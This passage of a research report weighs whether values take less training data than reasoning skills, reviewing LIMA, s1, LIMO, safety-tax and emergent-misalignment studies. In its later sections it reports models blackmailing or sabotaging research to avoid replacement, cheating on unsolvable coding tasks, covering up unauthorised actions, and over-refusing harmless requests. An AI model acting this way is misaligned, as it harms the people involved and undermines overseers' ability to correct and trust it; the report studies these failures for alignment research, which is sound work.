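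*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, which is that a model concentrates early in training on methods that already work, which can narrow its abilities, while longer training encourages exploration and can widen them. The evidence fits this fairly well. Yue and colleagues are probably right about the training runs they studied, but they didn't show that reinforcement learning can't add abilities, and they left open whether much longer training would add them.

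The dispute matters to the asymmetry claim mainly because it concerns how teachers get their skills. If long practice can produce skills that no demonstration contained, then a thousand examples may be enough to copy a skill but a poor guide to how much training it takes to create one.

### What developers disclose

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how much training their reasoning takes. OpenAI, for instance, said only that o1's reinforcement learning was large-scale. Guha and colleagues note that the complete training recipes aren't public.

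Developers who release their data give a clearer idea of how many examples they use. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics model trained first on 719,000 traces for 412,000 problems, then on 62,000 problems by reinforcement learning. After the first stage alone, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.5% on AIME 2024 and 45% on AIME 2025. One of the four collections behind those traces includes questions from the well-known small sets s1K and LIMO, which make up a tiny part of the total. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B used 3.9 million examples, according to Guha and colleagues.

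Developers may not need such large sets. SFTProbe's results suggest that many of the examples are redundant, though nobody has shown that a few thousand can reach the highest scores on the OpenThoughts3 curve. These public recipes also cover mathematics, coding and science, where answers are mostly easy to check. They provide little evidence about how much training a model needs for long tasks with tools, where a demonstration may run to hundreds of actions and success is harder to verify.

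## Can the cost of values and the cost of skills be measured in one unit?

LIMA and s1 each used exactly a thousand examples, but their results are hard to compare because one set contains far more text than the other and the two models had to meet quite different standards to succeed.

### How much is in a thousand examples?

LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and s1K's contain 4.7 million, more than six times as many. Example length also varies within each set. Articles from wikiHow make up a fifth of LIMA's examples but nearly half of its tokens. In s1K, geometry examples average about 5,100 tokens and computer science examples about 1,900.

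Only a tiny part of LIMA's data concerned values. The examples that Zhou and colleagues wrote themselves average 374 tokens, including the prompt. If the 13 refusals among them are of typical length, they total about 4,900 tokens, roughly the length of a single s1K example. By this count, LIMA's refusals took a thousandth as much text as s1's mathematics.

LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, and s1 solved 15 of 30 AIME problems without budget forcing, but these are different tests, so nobody can say which is the greater achievement. LIMA's result also depends on who sets the pass mark. When Zhou and colleagues read 50 of its answers to general prompts, they judged that 88% met the requirements of the prompt but only 50% were excellent. An AIME answer is either right or wrong, but how many right answers make a model "good at mathematics" is also a matter of choice.

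Tokens are also a poor measure of information. Measured in bits of loss, a token the model already expects carries almost no information, so a thousand copies of one refusal carry little more than a single copy. LIMA's responses would need about six times as many bits per token as s1K's to carry the same total. They may well have more bits per token, since people wrote them and a language model wrote s1K's, so the gap in bits is probably narrower than the gap in tokens.

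### The length of the shortest program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes a unit that deals with both problems, because it fixes a pass mark and then counts bits. A task T consists of the possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at pass mark δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

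C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The second definition gives the program free use of a pretrained model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Suppose the task is to solve 90% of a set of grade-school word problems. A program that does this without a pretrained model must contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation, so it is presumably very long. With the model, a few lines of prompt might be enough. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis then becomes the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The paper plots the best score found at each program length and doesn't set a cutoff for what counts as short.

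No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so any program that works gives only an upper limit on the task's complexity. The researchers looked for short programs of three kinds:

- A data program stores some training examples, which the model itself has helped to compress, and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- A parameter program stores the weights of a small add-on to the model, which the researchers trained beforehand on the full dataset.
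- A prompt program stores instructions or sample answers and places them before each question.

The length includes the script that runs the program, at 2,000 to 8,400 bits, but not the standard software libraries. The best programs used prompts at the shortest lengths, training data at middle lengths and parameters at the longest. So LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt, both arguments for the same hypothesis, are two ways of looking for points on one curve.

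### Mathematics against instruction following

The researchers measured three tasks: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase". They used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, each taken from the end of the main stage of pretraining.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
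|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 (BLEU) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruction following | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% (its best) |

Without help, Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and none of the three models scored above 29.6% in mathematics. The first row is therefore a remarkable result, and most of those 545 bytes may be the script. If the program was a prompt, the script took 3,704 bits (463 bytes), which leaves about 80 bytes for everything specific to mathematics.

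The first two rows also show how much the pass mark matters. The last six points in mathematics took a program 275 times as long. Comparing a value at an easy pass mark with a skill at a hard one could give almost any ratio.

One way to match the pass marks is to use the model's own best score on each task and count the bits needed to reach it. For Olmo 3 7B, instruction following took five times as many bits as mathematics and improved less. If instruction following counts as a value, this is the opposite of what the asymmetry claim implies. With random weights in place of pretrained ones, the best programs reached 26.6% on instruction following and 1.1% on mathematics, presumably because even meaningless text can satisfy instructions such as avoiding commas.

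The SmolLM3 results seem to show the reverse. Reaching SmolLM3's best mathematics score took a 50-billion-bit program, whereas slightly more than 10 million bits were enough for instruction following on every model. But 50 billion bits is about what it takes to store SmolLM3's three billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program was probably a fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that instead stored the compressed mathematics dataset, which takes only about 30 million bits, and repeated the same training should produce much the same weights. That would bring the two tasks within a factor of about three. So these measurements don't show that either task consistently needs a shorter program.

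Instruction following is also a weak stand-in for values. IFEval tests whether a model obeys simple rules, such as writing entirely in lowercase, so a model that writes a threatening letter in lowercase passes. Obeying such rules is part of the assistant's manner that LIMA taught, but IFEval doesn't test refusal, honesty or weighing one person's interests against another's. The measurements therefore count against a general rule that behaviour takes less training than skill, but they are little evidence about moral behaviour in particular.

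Measuring a value directly would require a task with a scoring rule, and it is easy to choose the wrong rule. Suppose the inputs are harmful requests and a response scores 1 if it is safe. A one-line program of about 300 bits that prints "Sorry, I can't help with that." would get a perfect score without any language model, so safety defined this way is one of the simplest tasks. It becomes difficult only when the inputs include harmless requests that look harmful and the rule penalizes refusing them.

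### What the checkpoints show

The researchers also compared models with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. Pretraining made good scores possible, but reaching them could still take a program of megabytes or more. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best scores further, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following, but it had a larger effect on program length. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, brought almost no further gain.

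The last step still used a lot of data overall. Post-training used 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 models and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3. That data included training material for both the mathematics and the instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the effect. Post-training had moved the information from the program into the weights, where the definition doesn't count it.

Comparing s1 with LIMA by the compressed size of their training sets in bits would give s1 an advantage, because its starting model had already been through post-training and LIMA's had not. A fair comparison has to use the same starting model θ for both tasks.

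Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. For example, a larger Olmo model produced the instruction-following data by writing ten candidate answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and a checker discarded the wrong ones. This work doesn't make the program any longer. Task complexity is a good measure of how much a model still has to learn for a task, but a developer also pays for teacher models, failed attempts and computing time.

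### A thousand safety examples for a reasoning model

No experiment has measured a value and a skill in bits on the same model with matched pass marks. The nearest substitutes are experiments that fine-tuned reasoning models on about a thousand safety examples. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1, which the s1 team had trained on R1's traces, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from one of two sources. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, follows every harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning traces. They then asked each model 1,000 new questions and used another model to count the harmful answers.

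| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |

Training on a thousand reasoning examples removed much of the starting model's caution, and training on a thousand refusals then made it more cautious than it had been at the start. But the refusals also left it worse at all three reasoning tests than it had been before training on s1K, a loss Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. The same loss occurred with LIMO. DirectRefusal cut its harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.2% but lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 34.9%, and SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it any safer.

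The harm measure is crude. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for "the f word" in Spanish. After long deliberation, s1.1 gave the word, which they count as a safety failure. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, got similar gains in safety with a far smaller loss in reasoning ability. They modelled their dataset on s1K and LIMO. They gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. R1 then wrote a response to each, reasoning from a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the responses on three criteria, and the team kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. From these they selected a balanced set of 1,000.

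After training on STAR-1, five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 gained an average of 40 points on safety and lost an average of 1.1 points on reasoning. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from 68.4% to 96.1% on safety and gained 1.3 points on reasoning. More data of ordinary quality helped much less. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% on safety after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples and 70.6% after 40,000, compared with 93.3% after STAR-1's 1,000. This resembles s1's comparison of 1,000 selected examples with the full 59,000, except that here the selected set was clearly better.

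Wang and colleagues found almost no safety tax and Huang and colleagues found a heavy one, and the number of examples can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher. The starting models also differed, because DeepSeek's models had learned to reason from 800,000 traces and s1.1 from a thousand. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on STAR-1 at the higher learning rate, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. So the same thousand examples can reduce reasoning ability very little or a great deal, depending on the model and how developers train it.

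Xie and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from training a model to write in an unfamiliar style. To test this, they had s1.1 restate the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With DirectRefusal, the average reasoning score after training was 48.7% with the restated examples and 18.5% with the original wording, while safety was slightly lower, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%. This fits the finding that s1-style training works best when the teacher's text is familiar to the student. But the absolute reasoning scores are doubtful, because the ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-7B came from scored 19.2% on MATH500 in their tests and 70.8% in Guha and colleagues'.

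The content of the examples also matters for safety itself. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless ones. When R1 wrote the responses in its usual way, a strong automated attack still succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model 54% of the time, down from 66%. This was because R1's reasoning often rejected the harmful request but wavered over how it was framed, such as whether to play the character the attacker had described. When the researchers told R1 to refuse without wavering, training on 1,000 new responses cut the attack's success rate to 12%, although both sets had passed the same safety filter. Average reasoning scores changed by 0.5 points.

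### Ten examples and the cost of telling requests apart

Xie and colleagues also tried training on only ten safety examples from DirectRefusal, STAR-1 or R1-ACT, another set of about a thousand. Ten from STAR-1 raised the 7-billion-parameter s1.1's safety score from 38.3% to 98.2%, practically the same as the full thousand. They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. This looks like strong evidence that values take few examples to instill, since nobody has raised a model's AIME score that far with ten examples.

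However, the models were also tested on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table's last column is the simple average of the two scores, so a program that always refuses would get 50%.

| Training set | Examples | Safe on harmful prompts | Answered harmless ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 0 | 38.3% | 100% | 69% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% | 71% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% | 75% |
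| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% | 64% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% | 74% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% | 66% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% | 90% |

Ten examples brought no real improvement on the combined score. They taught the model something close to the 300-bit program, which refuses whatever sounds bad. Only the full R1-ACT set did much better, and it was the only one of the three in which the model practised deciding that a request was harmless. The ten examples drawn from it were all harmful requests. The score uses equal weights, but someone worried mainly about catastrophic misuse would weight the first column more heavily. Still, teaching a model to refuse takes very little data, and teaching it to tell requests apart takes more.

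Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off and reduced it by adding up to 915 harmless examples to STAR-1. Two models' rate of answering harmless questions rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The smallest recent figure is 30 training prompts, which Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* to make a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer while largely preserving its mathematics score. At every step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has a strong Claude model grade each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. The reward covers helpfulness on harmless requests as well as safety on harmful ones. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of what the training required, since most of the information comes from the judge's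 grades.

### An experiment that would compare the two

A fair experiment would start from one base model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, so that researchers could check how much mathematics and moral discussion the data contained. They would then train some copies of the model on a skill and others on a value, and measure both in the same way.

The skill could be solving contest problems written after the model's training data ends. For the value, the researchers would mix harmful requests with harmless look-alikes, as in the table above, and include requests unlike those in training. It would also help if the starting model did about equally well on both tasks. If it already succeeds often at one and almost never at the other, the results will reflect that difference more than the amount of training each task needs. Latif and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 7B,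 before any safety training, gave unsafe answers to only 39% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, though rambling answers may also have counted as safe.

Next, the two pass marks need a common scale. One option is the share of the possible improvement that training achieves:

r = (s − s₀) / (s* − s₀)

Here s is the trained model's score, s₀ is its score before training, and s* is the best score the same model can reach with unlimited training data. For LIMO, if we treat the 2,000-example model as the best, training on the first 400 examples gives r = 0.77 on AIME. The researchers would train on sets from ten examples to a hundred thousand, compress each set with the base model, and compare how many bits it takes to reach r = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 for the skill and for the value. They would need several random draws at each size. They would also need to tune the learning rate equally carefully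 for both tasks, since it seems to have made a large difference in the safety experiments.

The teacher's contribution is harder to equalize, because a strong model can write both sets of examples but may teach one subject better than the other. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes safety training without a teacher, which steers a reasoning model towards refusal and trains it on the safety reasoning it then writes. The equivalent for mathematics would be to have the model make many attempts and train it on its own correct solutions. Using self-written data for both tasks would remove the teacher's contribution, and the researchers could report the number of attempts and judgments separately.

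They would also have to count the damage each kind of training does to the other. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score over safety training, or zero if the score holds or rises. The same subtraction can measure how much safety a model loses during reasoning training. Training s1.1's starting model on R1's thousand traces raised its rate of harmful answers by 44 points, so the data needed to make the model safe again should count as part of the data needed for that skill. Training on a mixture of both kinds of example would show whether developers can avoid needing this extra data.

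Comparing one skill with one value wouldn't be enough, because the result would depend on which ones the researchers picked. Learning to refuse obviously harmful requests would almost certainly take less training than learning olympiad geometry, but learning to weigh a patient's privacy against a relative's safety might well take more than learning long division. If the asymmetry claim is true, values should take less training than skills across a range of both, including the hard cases.

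## Do values taught by a small set spread as reasoning does?

A thousand examples can show a model only a few of the situations it will meet, so their usefulness depends on how well the model generalizes from them. LIMO's training problems were all mathematical, yet the model gained 23 points on graduate-level science questions. Values taught through a small set must also generalize, or the model will act on them only in familiar settings.

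### From mathematics to other subjects

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, tested whether training a model on mathematics also improves its other kinds of reasoning. They began with the older kind of training data, in which each problem has a short worked solution. They fine-tuned the open base model Mistral-7B on a mixture of these problems and ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned a second copy on the conversations alone. They then compared the two models on five mathematical tests and eight general ones, which included logic puzzles, science questions and common-sense questions.

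The mathematics data raised the score on grade-school word problems from 40.7% to 72.4%. On the general tests it did slight harm, lowering six of the eight scores by one to three points each. A second mathematics set, with solutions that used computer code, also lowered six. (The paper's text counts seven declines for the first set and eight for the second, but its scores show six for each.)

Long reasoning traces had a very different effect. Zhou and colleagues ran six general tests on LIMO, s1.1 and the model both were fine-tuned from. They kept the hardest of the earlier tests and added two on coding.

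| Test | Starting model | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1's questions with short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.4% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 21.1% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 65.4% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 55.1% | 60.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 93.3% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 80.6% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 69.3% | 77.5% | 65.9% | 52.1% |
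| HumanEval (writing code) | 87.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% |

For the last column, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten s1.1's training responses to about 420 tokens each, then fine-tuned on the same questions. That model did worse than the starting model on five of the six tests, so practice on those questions can't explain the gains. The habit of writing long working was the main thing that carried over. On LogiQA, LIMO's average response grew from 414 tokens to 2,303, while that of the model trained on short answers shrank to 208.

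The habit doesn't help everywhere. On CRUXEval, s1.1 wrote 14 times as much as the starting model and scored three points lower. LIMO gained only 5 points on GPQA in Zhou and colleagues' tests, far less than Ye and colleagues found. Ye and colleagues tested a later version of LIMO, and Zhou and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also improved some scores outside mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model gained 9 points on LogiQA and about 12 on both ARC-Challenge and HumanEval, but it did not improve on GPQA. On the three tests where it improved, its answers were about as long as before or shorter. Some of the gain may come from the base model learning to format its answers. The 7-billion-parameter models mostly wrote longer answers on the general tests. Their results were mixed,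 and one lost 13 points on HumanEval.

### From bad advice to a bad character

Small fine-tuning sets can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the data looks harmless. Training on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can do more damage. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a well-behaved model trains on something like code with hidden security flaws and then misbehaves in ways unrelated to code. Owain Evans, who worked on the study, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours Podcast with Qureshi (2026). The model became deceptive, gave malicious advice and, in one example, praised the Nazis.

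In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI measured the same effect by fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores on two health tests, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.35 and 0.30. Its scores on three tests outside medicine fell about as much, by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. Those tests covered misaligned behaviour, questions about the model's attitudes, and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models.

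Evans's leading explanation is that a chat model plays a character, the assistant, and fine-tuning can change what that character is like. Pretraining text contains few people who sabotage Python code but are kind and honest about everything else. A generally malicious character fits the examples equally well and was more probable before fine-tuning. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

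His team's smallest training set contained 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. Each fact is true of many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler, whom the data never mentions. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the examples. Those facts couldn't have taught the model Hitler's politics, just as Du and colleagues' twenty traces couldn't have taught a model contest mathematics. In both experiments the model already had the knowledge, and the examples brought it out.

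This is striking evidence that a model can take on a set of values from very few examples. The effect isn't limited to villains, as the team got a similar result with US presidents, but it depends on the model already knowing the character. Developers want an assistant with a particular combination of traits, and Evans notes that Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character it wants for Claude, runs to 100 pages. He expects that training a misaligned model on a small, narrow set of ethical examples would improve its behaviour more widely. But he thinks developers will still need an elaborate process to get the assistant they want, because there are many ways to be bad and any of them will do harm. With a billion users a month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour would affect a lot of people.

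Bad values don't always spread to every topic. When Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained poison, it behaved normally unless a question involved the sea. Asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A safety test without questions about the sea would have missed this. After further training on good data, models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

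Distillation could spread values along with skills. Evans's team trained a model on number sequences written by another model that liked owls, and the first model came to like owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. This may matter for the small reasoning sets that work best, because their teachers are often related to the student, as QwQ is to Qwen2.5. Nobody has shown that reasoning traces carry a teacher's values in this way, but checking each trace for bad content wouldn't rule that out.

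### The same examples, different values

The cases above suggest that a model learns from its examples partly by inferring what sort of character would have written them. If so, what the model already believes about its character should affect what the examples teach. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In that stage, a model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the document in which its developer describes how it should behave.

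In a toy experiment, they wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable things, and the other to a fondness for American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models that trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

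The examples alone could not have determined which value a model adopted, since they fit both values and also fit a model that only has opinions about cheese. Li and colleagues built the example to be ambiguous, so it shows what can happen but not how often. But ordinary safety examples are ambiguous in a similar way. A model that refuses to help a burglar may care about victims, or it may have learned to refuse requests containing the word "burglary".

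The second, more realistic experiment used the kind of test in which Lynch and colleagues had seen models resort to blackmail. In this version, the model learns that it may be replaced and gets a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, with no tools and no threat of replacement.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before these interventions | 68% | 54% |
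| Fine-tuning on good conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the model acted harmfully. With the documents, Li and colleagues needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to get similar results from Qwen2.5-32B, and between 10 and 60 times less with Qwen3-32B, depending on whether the examples included reasoning. But the documents came to 41 million tokens, nearly nine times as much text as s1K. As with LIMO, the fine-tuning set could be small because of earlier training. With enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero.

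Li and colleagues also compared a spec that only listed five rules with one that explained the reasons for them. Models that learned the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. On Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the reasons cut this from 20% to 2%, while a spec of the same length that added more detailed rules instead cut it to 12%.

### Training on the test

Anthropic had run into the same problem in its own products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail by Claude 4 models to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it didn't carry over well to a model that could act. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved even more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

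The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could reach it unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

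| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in test-like cases | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of case, with ethical reasoning in the response | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right behaviour in situations close to the test's barely helped. The much better results in the third row came from responses in which the assistant explained why it was declining. But even the versions that did well on the test didn't misbehave less in a separate automated audit, which covered a much wider range of situations. The company saw something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far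 more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

Training on advice did carry over to actions. In the advice chats, the user faces a dilemma, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by getting around some form of oversight, and the assistant only gives thoughtful advice. Yet a model trained on 3 million tokens of these chats, less text than s1K contains, matched the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it had the best overall misbehaviour score in the audit. Going from advice in a chat to actions in a simulated company is arguably as large a step as going from mathematics to logic puzzles, so this is the closest values counterpart to s1 and LIMO.

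As with s1K, the small number of examples doesn't reflect much of the work. Claude wrote the prompts and responses, then rewrote each response against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than without this training. The starting model had also been through Anthropic's earlier safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues got further gains by training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained on the documents didn't fully adopt the lessons as their own, and still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

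### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to produce the reverse of emergent misalignment. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for those traits in 12 fields, from law to engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for meeting them. These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture, and a comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training.

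The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built for their own purposes. The average gain was 9.1 points. After correcting for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A stricter experiment limited the 5% to conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The breadth of these gains compares well with that of LIMO's gains outside mathematics.

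The training also made the model refuse more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers counted only the prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain the improvement. The conversations themselves don't explain it either, because rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations brought no significant improvement on any of the ten tests the researchers checked. The rewards for good behaviour also didn't reduce any measured skill. The model scored 4.7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 7.1 points higher on a test of software engineering, whereas Huang and colleagues badly damaged s1.1's reasoning by training it on a thousand refusals.

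The results are limited as evidence about small sets, partly because five percent of a reinforcement-learning run can be a lot of training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may also be closer to the training than they look, because a test of cheating on code and a conversation about honest medical advice may both depend on a general tendency to be honest. They see this as part of their hypothesis that good behaviour comes from a fairly small number of traits. Across OpenAI's models, though, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, at 0.107 on average, so a model that does well on one doesn't reliably do well on another. The gain was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests that used data from real users.

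The training also made good behaviour harder to undo. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's scores on the three tests outside medicine fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, much less than in the original experiment. However, the model in the original experiment had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

### How far, and in which direction

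Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). He also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and attempted to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These cases are more serious evidence than a benchmark score. His post came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries well beyond its examples, and they warned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

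Some short training runs carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer automated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. That time excludes the agents' search for a good method, and researchers already knew how to measure these faults. For faults of that kind, values training can take about as little compute as s1's reasoning training and still spread.

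These results count against a general rule that values spread less than reasoning does. Training on bad medical advice changed a model's behaviour well outside medicine, and so did rewarding good behaviour in conversations about health. Where values spread poorly, as with Anthropic's 10,000 test-like cases, the examples mostly showed what to do without giving the reasons. Training on short mathematics solutions also spread poorly, and it too spread further when the thinking was included.

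The bigger contrast is in how easily developers can choose the direction in which training spreads. LIMO's examples taught a habit of working at length, which is useful in most subjects with right answers, so developers didn't need to worry much about where it spread. In the values cases, no one could have predicted the outcomes from the examples. The same conversations about cheese led to thrift in one model and patriotism in another, and a set of poisoned recipes produced bad advice about shipping.

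Researchers have started to predict how training a model on one value affects its other values. A 2026 write-up, *may research note*, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on one of nine rules at a time, such as not telling white lies or not using stereotypes, and measuring how much its adherence to the other eight changed. The pattern was far from random. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a similar model, the rank correlation between the two patterns was about 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their best method of predicting the pattern without training on the rules was to compare how the model represents each value internally, and those predictions had a correlation of about 0.32 with the measured pattern. The rules were simple and the models small, but for now training another model is the better way to predict which other values will change.

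## Does the result remove the asymmetry?

LIMA brought out good behaviour, and s1 and LIMO brought out contest mathematics, with training sets of about the same size. This suggests a challenge to the asymmetry claim, although nobody seems to have published the full argument. This report builds it from the comparisons that the s1 and LIMO teams made with LIMA, though neither team drew a conclusion about values.

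1. Pretraining gives a model many latent abilities, including much of what it needs for contest mathematics and for behaving as people would like.
2. A small set of good examples can bring out a latent ability, even one as difficult as contest mathematics.
3. So if a small set makes a model behave well, the likely reason is that the behaviour was latent.
4. The small size of the set is no sign that values are easier to instill than skills, because a small set can work for a latent skill too.

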